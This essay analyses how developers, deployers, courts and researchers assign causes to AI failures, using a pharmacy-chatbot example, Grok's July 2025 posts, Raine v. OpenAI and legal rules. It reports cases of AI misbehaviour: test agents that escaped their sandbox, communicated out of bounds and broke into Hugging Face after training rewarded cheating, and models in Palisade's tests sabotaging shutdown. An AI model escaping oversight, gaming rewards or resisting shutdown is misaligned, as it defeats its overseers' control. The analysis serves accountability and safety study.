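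### Experiments in which an AI system is a candidate cause

When an AI system breaks a rule, people could judge it as they would a person or as they would an object. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on theft from bank accounts, in which people in the UK and US rated how far each party had caused the losses, from 0 to 100. In the first, 50 people read that a user told an AI system to make money and that the system decided to do it by hacking accounts. On average, they rated the system 80 and the user 42. In their explanations, 26% of responses mentioned intent or foresight, 20% autonomy, and 18% a broken norm.

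The second study varied how much the system decided for itself, and just over 50 people read each version. When the user ordered the system to hack the accounts, the user scored 82 and the system 62, although the system carried out the theft and both had broken the same rule. When the system chose the method, it scored 80 and the user 51. Letting the system choose the goal as well, in pursuit of power, made no significant difference (78 for the system and 48 for the user).

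Then Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. If the AI ordered the theft, people rated the person about 84 and the AI about 56. The human was therefore rated higher than the AI both when giving this order and when obeying it. If the AI asked only for money and the person decided to steal it, the person was rated above 90 and the AI below 30. Before the swap, an AI that made the same decision had been rated 80. People seem to apply the same rule more strictly to a human than to a machine, and Carro and Lagnado think this is because people see the machine as less free to refuse.

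Another study included the system's developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, but it released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. People rated the developer's causal role about the same whether it knew of the danger or had failed to check. Mentioning the developer lowered people's ratings of the user and left their ratings of the AI largely unchanged.

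The last study split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. When the user asked only for money, the tool scored 78, the language model 69 and the user 25, compared with 51 for the user when the story described a single system. An investigator who lists a chatbot's model, retrieval software and filter as separate conditions may therefore make the customer or the pharmacy chain look less important, simply by giving readers more things to name.

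The earlier studies that Carro and Lagnado review conflict on whether people blame humans or machines more. In studies of self-driving cars, people blamed the system more than the human. In a farming study, they blamed a robot less than a human or a company that had made the same decision. In healthcare, they judged humans and machines about equally.

All of Carro and Lagnado's stories are about theft, which is both rare and forbidden, and they did not vary how often the systems steal or what the developer had promised. So we can't infer from their results whether people would name the pharmacy's prompt, its filter or its weights as the cause. A direct test would be to describe the chatbot and change one fact at a time: the share of deployers that use the prompt, whether the terms forbid switching off the filter, and whether the published standard covers dosing questions.

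### Which comparison group sets the statistical norm

If we use frequencies alone, we still have to say what we are counting. The chain's prompt is the unusual condition compared with all deployers, but other comparison groups give other answers. Suppose 40% of pharmacies that run chatbots tell them never to refer anyone to a pharmacist, and only 1% switch off the filter. Suppose also that the chain has used the new version for 10 of the past 100 days and has kept the same prompt and filter setting for all 100. The measure for conjunctive cases then gives these scores.

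| Comparison group | Chain's prompt | Missing filter | New version |
|---|---|---|---|
| All deployers | 0.982 | 0.902 | 0.002 |
| Pharmacies that run chatbots | 0.604 | 0.994 | 0.004 |
| This chatbot over the past 100 days | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |

A different condition ranks first in each group. If the group is narrowed to this chatbot's own replies to this customer's request, all three conditions get 0.06 and the random draw gets 1. Mackie's causal field raised the same difficulty for background conditions. The difficulty is more awkward here, because the abnormal condition was meant to explain why people settle on one field without discussing it.

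The ranking of causes also depends on whether we count deployers or requests. If the 2% of deployers with the chain's prompt handled half of all requests, the prompt would score 0.55 by requests and the missing filter 0.95, so the filter would rank first. Providers usually know how many requests each customer sends, but outsiders usually don't, so an outside investigator may be unable to work out what is normal.

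Summers explains that Hart and Honoré separated inquiries that explain a puzzling event from inquiries that assign responsibility for it, and argued that both use the same principles. The two kinds of inquiry may still need different comparison groups. An engineer puzzled by a sudden rise in dangerous replies has good reason to compare it with the past 100 days. A court deciding whether the pharmacy chain was careless would do better to compare it with other pharmacies, since they face the same danger. An average across all deployers would be of little use to either, because it includes companies whose chatbots discuss shoes and train times.

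Even the right comparison group can mislead if its members are badly run. Companies in a new industry may copy a dangerous setting from one another before anyone has seen it fail, and the setting could then count as wrong only under a rule.

### Which text sets the prescriptive norm

The rule might come from the developer's published specification of how its model should behave, its usage policy for everyone who uses the model, its contract with the deployer, or laws on medicines, product safety or consumer protection. In the pharmacy example, the filter is abnormal under the terms, while the weights are abnormal under the published standard. If a law required automated advice about medicines to mention a pharmacist, the prompt would break it, even though the developer's terms allow the prompt.

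Norms of proper function have the same problem. People can usually tell what a lever is for by looking at the machine. But nobody designs a model's weights one by one for a purpose, so how the model should behave depends mostly on what its developer has written or promised. If the developer has published nothing about dosing questions, a model that answers them has hardly malfunctioned by the developer's own standard. An investigator would then have to fall back on what a reasonable customer expects, which is another prescriptive norm and a vaguer one.

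Some texts have little to do with the harm. Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a company with corrupt owners that makes very expensive dolls, whose rules exist only to keep production efficient. They think that breaking such a rule might not be morally wrong, but that the rule can still guide repairs, as a machine's design does. A developer's terms usually mix rules of different kinds. A clause that requires a filter protects customers, while a clause about late payment protects the developer. If the chain had been behind on its bills when the chatbot gave the dangerous reply, it would have been in breach, but nobody should call the unpaid bill the cause. (It isn't even a but-for condition, unless the developer would have cut off the service.)

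Investigators could sensibly count a condition as abnormal only if it breaks a written rule that applied to whoever controlled the condition, was in force at the time, and was meant to prevent this sort of harm. In the pharmacy case, the missing filter and the new version count as abnormal. The prompt does not, however rare it is, unless a law forbids it. Naming two causes may be untidy, but *Plural Causes* reports that people readily select more than one cause from a complex set.

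Ranking the developer's terms against its standard is harder. The chain agreed to the terms, whereas the standard may be only a public promise, which companies can word loosely. But the developer wrote both. It could have required a filter because it expected its model to miss the standard, then pointed to the chain's breach when the model did. Neither company writes the law, which is a good reason to start there when a law applies.

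## Why developers, deployers and users name different causes

If we leave norms aside and return to Collingwood's view, the cause is whatever the person asking can change. The developer, the pharmacy chain and the customer can change different things, so each can sincerely name a different cause of the same dangerous reply.

### What each party controls

| Party | Controls directly | Can influence |
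|---|---|---|
| Developer | The weights, the terms, the published standard | Prompts and filters, by changing or enforcing the terms |
| Pharmacy chain | The prompt, the filter, which model it rents | The weights, by complaining or moving to another developer |
| Customer | The question, and what they do with the answer | The prompt and the filter, by complaining or going to another pharmacy |

The developer has the most power here. It wrote the terms that permit prompts like the chain's, so it could forbid them. It could also run the output filter on its own servers, where no deployer could switch it off. The chain has no comparable control over the weights. A developer who says "the prompt is up to the deployer" is describing an arrangement it chose.

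The customer can't change the reply, except by asking a different question. But the reply did harm only because the customer acted on it, so the customer can sensibly conclude, "I should have checked with a pharmacist." The same criticism would sound much worse from the chain, which had told its chatbot never to refer anyone to a pharmacist.

### Whose cases count

The chain has to look after its own customers, for whom the prompt is the best thing to change, while the developer has to look after every deployer's customers. If we again assume independent choices and equal numbers of requests, the new version's average rate of harm breaks down as follows.

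| Kind of deployer | Share of deployers | Harmful replies per 1,000 | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt, filter on | 88.2% | 2 | 1.764 |
| Ordinary prompt, filter off | 9.8% | 4 | 0.392 |
| Prompt like the chain's, filter on | 1.8% | 20 | 0.360 |
| Prompt like the chain's, filter off | 0.2% | 60 | 0.120 |
| **All deployers** | **100%** | | **2.636** |

Deployers with an ordinary prompt and a working filter account for two thirds of the harm because there are so many of them. A chatbot set up like the chain's is 30 times as dangerous as one of theirs, but such chatbots account for less than 5% of the harm.

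Going back to the previous version cuts this average to 0.044, while banning such prompts cuts it only to 2.2 and requiring a filter cuts it only to 2.36. The ban and the filter together would cut it only to 2.0, so a developer that blamed its deployers and enforced both rules perfectly would leave three quarters of the harm in place.

This result holds even without the assumption of independence. If everyone who wrote such a prompt had also switched off the filter, the average would be 3.32. The previous version would cut it to 0.08, while a ban on the prompts would again cut it to 2.2.

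Nor does it matter much how common the prompts are. Let $q$ be the share of requests that go to chatbots with a prompt like the chain's, and let one request in ten go to a chatbot without a filter, whatever its prompt. The new version alone produces 2 harmful replies per 1,000 with the filter on and 4 with it off, and so does the prompt alone. Either one therefore averages

$$0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 4 = 2.2.$$

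Banning the prompts leaves the new version in use everywhere, so the average is 2.2. Going back to the previous version leaves only the prompts, so the average is $2.2q$. At the chain, $q = 1$, so the two repairs are equally effective. For any smaller $q$, the developer prevents more harm by changing its weights than by banning the prompts.

The chain can therefore be right to fix its prompt while the developer is right to fix its weights. "Our prompt caused this" and "our weights caused this" conflict only when each side claims to have found *the* cause for everybody. A regulator might name a different cause, because it also has to account for chatbots built on other developers' models. It might do best to look for something all of them lack, such as a rule about automated dosing advice.

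### When a party names somebody else's condition

In real disputes, companies often blame something the other party controls, so differences in control can't explain the whole disagreement. If they did, the developer would blame its weights and the chain would blame its prompt, since those are what each can change. A company that blames something it can't change also can't defend its choice by saying it was only looking for something to repair.

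One test of a company's explanation for its own failure is whether it names causes the company controls. A developer that says "the chain wrote a reckless prompt" fails, but it would pass if it said "we allowed prompts like that" or "we released a model that is too eager to please".

A company can fail the test in good faith. Another pharmacy, with an ordinary prompt and a working filter, will still see 2 harmful replies per 1,000. It can fairly blame the weights, because it has nothing left to repair short of giving up the chatbot or the model. A company that blames a part it doesn't control should therefore also say how much harm would remain if it repaired everything it does control. The chain in the example would have to report 2 harmful replies per 1,000 instead of 60, and the developer 4 instead of 60, so neither could claim that its own choices made no difference.

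A company that controls several causes can also pass the test easily by naming the least embarrassing one. The test doesn't help in judging people who sue, since a plaintiff has to name something the defendant did.

### Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok answered users on X with antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and called itself "MechaHitler". The company stopped the replies that evening. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) records two explanations. On July 9, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which pointed to the model's character and to the users who took advantage of it. Late that Friday, xAI instead blamed an update to "an upstream code path" that had put discarded instructions back into use. The update was made at about 11 p.m. on July 7 and was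 live for 16 hours.

xAI's engineers searched for the harmful part of the instructions by removing pieces and watching what changed, a method called ablation. They identified three passages. The first instructed Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", the second to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement ahead of its "core values" and to reinforce hate speech already present in a thread.

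xAI blamed the system prompt rather than the underlying language model, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. The ablations support the first half of that claim. If the same model stops praising Hitler when the lines go, the lines were a but-for condition. They can't support the second half, because the model stayed the same throughout. In Mackie's terms, the weights were part of the field.

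Giving other companies' models the same three passages and the same threads would test the second half. If those models also praised Hitler, the instructions would be enough to explain the failure with almost any weights. If they mostly declined, Grok's weights were a but-for condition too, as in the pharmacy case, where the same prompt produces 20 harmful replies with the new version and 2 with the old one. The second result seems more likely, because none of the three passages mentions Jews or Hitler, and plenty of companies want their chatbots to sound human and match a customer's tone.

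The Decoder gave other reasons for doubt. Musk had presented Grok as a political counterweight to models like ChatGPT and had said he wanted to train it on "politically incorrect facts". Grok 4's written reasoning showed it searching for Musk's posts on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and xAI said it meant to correct that in the model itself. So xAI planned to fix one political fault by changing the weights, while ruling them out as the cause of another. The revised prompt still told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, as long as it had good evidence for them.

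xAI passes the test of control, since it owned both the code and the instructions. It also trained the model, though, and it ran the service, so a difference between a developer's powers and a deployer's can't explain why it chose the prompt. There is an innocent explanation. Engineers who ask what changed overnight will find the update, and they can reverse an update in minutes. There is a convenient one as well, because xAI sells access to its models, and a fault in one bot's instructions needn't worry the buyers. An outsider can't tell from the statement which of these was at work.

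It was also the second time in two months that xAI had traced offensive posts to Grok's instructions, after the "white genocide" posts in May. If bad instructions keep reaching the bot and the model keeps following them, the more stable causes are the company's process for approving changes and the model's tendency to follow such instructions, both of which xAI controlled.

### The user's misuse or the company's design: *Raine v. OpenAI*

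Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. That August his family sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). (Strict liability means that the maker of a defective product is liable even if it was careful.)

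The family blames the design. According to Fortune (2025), they allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement and session length above safety. They also allege that OpenAI cuts off users who ask for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm.

In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI listed possible causes that included "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The company pointed out that its rules required a user of Adam Raine's age to have a parent's permission, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed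 to act".

In the filing, OpenAI also argued that the teenager's death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company cited risk factors that predated his use of the chatbot by several years, and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

These two arguments need different evidence. The second implies that he would have died whatever ChatGPT had done. Under the misuse argument, ChatGPT may have contributed, but his own conduct was the cause. Earlier risk factors are relevant to the second argument but don't settle it, because a chatbot's answers may matter most to someone already at risk. The referrals to help show that the model often did what OpenAI wanted, but the family's complaint is that the conversations continued anyway.

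"Unforeseeable use" is the weakest item on the list. A company that prohibits people from using its product for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards has foreseen that some will try. The rules were also meant to protect the person OpenAI accuses of breaking them. The House of Lords faced a similar problem in *Reeves* and held that the police couldn't escape liability by pointing to the act they had a duty to prevent.

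OpenAI's court filing fails the test of control because it names the user's conduct and history. On the day Adam's family sued, however, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, including how it blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. The post is the better guide to protecting other users, because changes OpenAI makes can affect every conversation, not just one teenager's. We can't tell from it whether a different design would have saved Adam.

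No court has decided between the two accounts. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines' (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 coordinated suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would take it outside strict product liability. The families argue that it is a product and that choices such as putting emotional intimacy above safety are defects.

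### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on difficult computer-security problems when agents running on them escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents exploited flaws in a file service made by another company, flaws in Hugging Face's own systems, and passwords that some Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The file service's maker, Hugging Face and those users could each truthfully say that their own mistake let the agents in, and each would have something to fix.

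OpenAI had by far the most to repair. In OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, the company traced the break-in largely to its own decisions:

- **Training.** Cheating on tasks became more common during a training run behind the main model, and the training rewarded it. OpenAI also thinks that teaching agents to work in teams had led them to communicate where they weren't supposed to.
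- **The tasks.** None of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, and some of the problems may have no solution. The agents rarely gave up. Of the problems they discussed on an improvised message board, 93% came from those 198.
- **Missing safeguards.** OpenAI had not applied the protections of its public products to these tests. When it later measured how often a model attacked infrastructure during the same kind of test, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software.
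- **Monitoring.** The monitors that read models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current ones would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.
- **Missed warnings.** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet in late May. The people who handled a related security incident on July 5 didn't grasp what this meant.

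OpenAI's explanation passes the test of control much more convincingly than xAI's statement did, because it included training among the causes along with the settings OpenAI could quickly change. However, Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company didn't publish the prompt its researchers had given the agents. The hundredfold comparison changes both the prompt and the software around the model, so it can't show how much the prompt mattered. Outsiders with the original wording and access to the models could test one change at a time.

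California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint attributes that choice to a company culture that put growth and speed above safety, and alleges that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

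The two accounts share most of their facts, including dangerous models, missing safeguards and warnings that nobody acted on in time. OpenAI's engineers trace the failure to things engineers can rebuild. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can ask a judge to order a company to change how it does business. He is also seeking civil penalties and the profits from the practices he objects to, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026). A cause such as "a culture that puts growth first" is useful to someone with those powers but would be of little use to someone configuring a test environment. So part of the disagreement is an honest difference of standpoint, although a prosecutor, like any plaintiff, also gains from describing the defendant's choices as the cause.

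The state's lawyers and OpenAI disagree about how OpenAI found out. The lawyers write that, by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI says that its own monitoring raised an alert on July 19, that on July 20 its staff linked the alert to the break-in, and that it then notified Hugging Face. Forlini adds that Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16, and that OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer. In both accounts, OpenAI's monitoring did not detect the break-in while it was happening.

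*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The reply has some merit, since Anthropic's Claude models also broke into real systems during security tests. But it changes the causal field by comparing OpenAI with other labs, and a problem they all share can't explain why OpenAI is in court. The state is comparing OpenAI's tests with OpenAI's own public products. In that comparison the safeguards make the difference, and the company's own measurement suggests that it is a large one.

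OpenAI also called the break-in a "warning shot", showing that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed". This is true and compatible with the state's claim that the attack was foreseeable, because people can foresee harm that nobody directs. Dam owners, for example, have to inspect their dams for faults that could make them burst.

### How the law limits the choice of cause

Courts limit which causes defendants can successfully blame. Defendants often argue that the injured person misused the product. Under California's standard jury instruction on this defence, the maker must prove that the misuse was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable" and should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. The pharmacy's developer would struggle to prove this, because it permitted prompts like the chain's and could have known that one deployer in ten switches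 off the filter.

Misuse that falls short of this can still reduce what a defendant pays. California has divided damages by comparative fault since *Li v. Yellow Cab* (1975), and its Supreme Court extended the practice to strict product liability in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). This gives each defendant a financial reason to blame someone else. Suppose the pharmacy customer sues both companies for negligence and has lost $100,000 in wages and medical costs, and the jury awards another $200,000 for pain. It puts 50% of the fault on the chain, 40% on the developer and 10% on the customer. Under Proposition 51, which California voters passed in 1986, the customer can collect 90% of the lost wages and medical costs, or $90,000, from either company. For the pain, each company owes only its own percentage, so the developer owes $80,000. The developer saves $20,000 for every ten points of fault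 it shifts to the chain, and if the chain is bankrupt, the customer loses that money.

Under section 1151 of California's Evidence Code, a plaintiff can't use a later repair to prove that the defendant was negligent. This encourages companies to fix what they control, such as their own chatbots. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), though, the state's Supreme Court held that this protection doesn't cover claims of strict product liability. Whether the Raines can use OpenAI's later improvements against it may therefore depend partly on whether ChatGPT is a product.

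AB 316, a newer Californian statute in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm" alleged by the plaintiff. Neither the pharmacy chain nor the developer could defend itself against the customer by saying that the model had acted on its own. Defendants can still offer other defences, and evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. The chain can still blame the weights, and the developer can still blame the prompt. Defendants can also still argue that the user misused the system, as OpenAI did.

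The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. That settles for Europe the question that the San Francisco court still has to decide. A court must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when judging whether it is defective. A company can't use its terms to exclude liability to an injured person.

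Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person isn't reduced because someone else's act also contributed to the damage. If the new version were defective, the developer would owe the customer full compensation even though the chain had switched off the filter, and could then try to recover part of it from the chain. The customer's own fault can still reduce the sum. A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product, but not if it controlled the software and the defect came from an update or the lack of one needed for safety. A developer that updates its model for every customer at once could hardly claim that it lacked control.

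## What rerunning a model can show about the causes of a failure

A court, an engineer and a company may use different rules to choose the cause, but all of them first need to know which conditions made a difference. With a chatbot, investigators can change the weights, the prompt, the sampling or the deployment conditions while holding the other three fixed, then send the same request many times and count the harmful replies. To test the weights, for example, they swap in the previous model version. To test the effect of random sampling, they change nothing and see how much the replies differ. With an agent, they can restart from a recorded point in the middle of a run, as Anthropic did in its inquiry into Claude's break-ins during security tests.

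Investigators need many reruns because harmful replies are often rare. The pharmacy chatbot gives a dangerous reply 6% of the time, so an investigator who sends the customer's request ten times has a 54% chance of seeing no dangerous replies. If 60 replies in 1,000 are harmful, the true rate is probably between 47 and 76 per 1,000. If the chain removes its instruction and 4 replies in 1,000 are harmful, the new rate is probably between 2 and 10 per 1,000. The ranges don't overlap, so the instruction almost certainly made a difference.

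### Rerunning with nothing changed

How much the replies differ depends partly on the temperature, a setting that operators choose. The software divides every token's score by the temperature $T$ before it turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{\ell_v/T}}{\sum_{v'} e^{\ell_{v'}/T}}$$

Lowering the temperature widens the gaps between scores. If "take" scores 2.0 and "ask" scores 1.0, the chance of "take" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 81% at 0.7, 97% at 0.3 and 100% at zero.

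Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often random sampling changes whether a model refuses a harmful request. Four fairly small models, with 7 to 12 billion weights each, answered every one of 876 such requests 20 times, five at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another model labelled each of the 70,080 replies as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label.

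Some of these changes were small. On average 24.9% of requests got mixed labels, but that falls to 17.8% if we count partial help as compliance, and to 11.4% if we count it as refusal. When all the replies were sampled at the same temperature, 7.8% of requests got mixed labels at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. Even at temperature 0, the models gave different replies to the same request, probably because of the rounding effects that Thinking Machines described. The judge was also inconsistent. One model gave five identical replies to each of 154 requests, and the judge gave mixed labels to 9 of these sets.

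For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the most common label among all 20 replies 92.5% of the time. When Larsen compared only replies at the same temperature, that figure was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

The most common label is a poor guide to rare failures, however. Three reruns of the pharmacy chatbot would produce a harmless majority 99% of the time, so an investigator who went by the majority would conclude that nothing was wrong. To find out why one customer in 17 received a dangerous dose, the investigator has to estimate how often the chatbot gives dangerous doses.

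The draw also mattered much more for some requests than for others. Larsen classed a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 about self-harm were. So the draw can be a but-for condition of one reply and make no difference to another. The weights and the request together determine how much is left to chance, which is a reason not to attribute a failure to bad luck alone.

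### The dispute over models that resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the computer it was working on. Some models sabotaged the shutdown so that they could finish. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that in one set of 100 runs per model, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown 79 times, its codex-mini 30 times, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 9 times and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 3 times. Since the models faced the same test, the differences suggest that the weights mattered.

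Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the instructions mattered too. The model had been told to finish the problems but also given instructions that would stop it from finishing, with no clear indication of which took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, they describe rerunning each version of a similar test 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

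| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown message may come and that the model must comply | 84% |
| Clear statement that complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same statement, plus news that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| No warning, but the shutdown comes after the model has finished the task | 100% |

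With the clear statement, o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each model. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 per 1,000. The researchers concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. They didn't rule out such a drive, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to give much evidence of one.

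Google DeepMind counted a run as a failure to comply unless Gemini immediately requested the next problem, so even looking around the files first counted as a failure. Palisade counted only successful sabotage. The 7% in the table therefore doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs.

Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, which reduced the resistance but didn't remove it in every model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and found it less effective than their own. Palisade agreed that the models were mostly trying to finish their task, and said it had never claimed they had a drive to survive. It also argued that people who search long enough can find a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain the behaviour. The same worry applies to prompts that produce bad behaviour, but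 Palisade said it had found the resistance on about its second attempt.

These results are compatible. Gemini would not have resisted without the instructions, but tests on one unchanged model can't rule out its weights as a cause too. The same is true of xAI's tests of Grok's instructions. Models given the same instructions differed a great deal.

Commenters on the post stressed the role of the weights. One argued that a developer can write a clear instruction for each bad behaviour it knows about, but not for those it hasn't thought of. A model that puts its task ahead of an ambiguous order to stop might do the same in other situations. The researchers accepted that clearer instructions are a "sticking plaster", and said they had used them only to find out what made the difference in this test. Learning how the model behaves elsewhere would require rerunning it in many other settings, with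 instructions that ordinary customers might write.

### Counting the harmful replies

Every count of harmful replies depends on a person or a model deciding which replies are harmful. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one judge model with 12 differently worded sets of instructions. The judge labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies as harmful, depending on the wording. Across six models, the harmful rate varied by 13.4 percentage points on average, and by 10.8 points even when only the surface phrasing changed.

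A judge's mistakes can make a cause look weaker than it is. Suppose the judge in the pharmacy case wrongly flags one in every 100 harmless replies. The count of harmful replies rises from 60 to about 69 with the full setup, and from 4 to about 14 without the chain's prompt. Removing the prompt then seems to prevent 80% of the harm, when it actually prevents 93%. Investigators can guard against this by using the same judge throughout and reading a sample of the replies themselves.

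### What an outsider cannot tell from the outputs

Customers, journalists and most researchers see only what a chatbot writes. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, proves that this text alone can't show whether a tendency comes from the weights or from software that adjusts the token scores while the model is running. Companies already have uses for such software. Some watermarks, for instance, slightly raise the chances of certain tokens so that a detector can later recognise the text.

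The proof is short. Let $P(w)$ be the probability that the model gives to token $w$, and let $Q(w)$ be any other set of probabilities that somebody wants users to see. The only condition is that $Q$ must not use a token that the model gives no chance at all. The added layer changes each token's score by $\ln[Q(w)/P(w)]$. Adding a number to a score multiplies the token's probability by $e$ to the power of that number, so the new probability is proportional to

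$$P(w) \times e^{\ln[Q(w)/P(w)]} = P(w) \times \frac{Q(w)}{P(w)} = Q(w).$$

The $Q(w)$ already sum to 1, so the layer produces exactly $Q$. A different model with no added layer could also produce $Q$, and nobody could distinguish the two systems by their outputs.

For example, if the pharmacy chatbot has only two possible replies, we can compare a cautious model with an added layer to a less cautious model without one.

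| Reply | Cautious model alone | Change to the score | Cautious model with the layer | Less cautious model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask a pharmacist" | 98% | −0.04 | 94% | 94% |
| A dangerous dose | 2% | +1.10 | 6% | 6% |

The layer multiplies the chance of the dangerous reply by 3 and the chance of the safe one by about 0.96. A million reruns of either system would produce about 60,000 dangerous replies. In a real chatbot, the layer could make a similar adjustment at every token, because the adjustment can depend on the text so far.

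The pharmacy chain can learn only a little more than its customers. It can rerun the chatbot with a new prompt or a working filter and measure how much difference each makes, but it can't inspect what the developer supplies. When the chain says that "the new version" raised the rate from 4 to 60 per 1,000, the change could be in the weights, in instructions the developer added or in a runtime layer.

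Camargo's proof that two systems can match doesn't show that they are equally likely. A layer that copied another model on every possible request would need that model's probabilities for every possible text, and few companies would have a reason to build one. The ambiguity matters more for narrow tendencies, such as favouring one brand, because either training or a simple layer could easily produce them. Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly adjusts its models in this way.

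### Records that would settle the question

People with more access can remove much of the ambiguity, provided somebody has kept the right records.

| Record | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|
| Each model version, kept unchanged and available | Run the old and new weights with everything else the same |
| The complete text the model received | Check for instructions added by the developer |
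| A dated log of changes to filters, sampling settings and serving software | See what else changed when the failures began |
| The random seed, the sampling software and the state of the server | Replay the reply that one customer received |

Outsiders often can't even set a seed. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026), researchers tested how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 responds to cues about a user's background. OpenAI's interface didn't let them set a seed, so they sent each of 3,600 prompts five times to measure the variation. Even a seed would not be enough without the other records. At a temperature of 0, one of Larsen's models gave five identical replies to only 17.6% of requests.

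An investigator also needs records they can trust. Camargo suggests running the model on secure hardware that signs a timestamped digital fingerprint of the weights, runtime settings and code. A developer could then prove which system had answered on the day of the overdose, though not that the system was safe.

With still more access, researchers can look for causes inside the prompt or the weights. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use a model's token probabilities to score each part of a prompt by how much it raised the probability $\Pr$ of the recorded reply:

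$$A = \ln \frac{\Pr(\text{reply given the prompt})}{\Pr(\text{reply given the prompt with that token unknown})}$$

If the word "never" in the pharmacy prompt made the reply 15 times as likely, it would score about 2.7. The score applies to the exact wording of the reply, so a token could score highly because it affected the phrasing and not the dose. An investigator would still have to rerun the model without the token to see whether the dose changed.

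In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) ran a harmful request through small models, replaced part of each model's internal activity with the activity from a similar harmless request, and measured how far the probabilities for the next token moved towards the harmless case. Replacing activity in the later layers moved them furthest. This could help a developer decide where to look, but it would not help a pharmacy.

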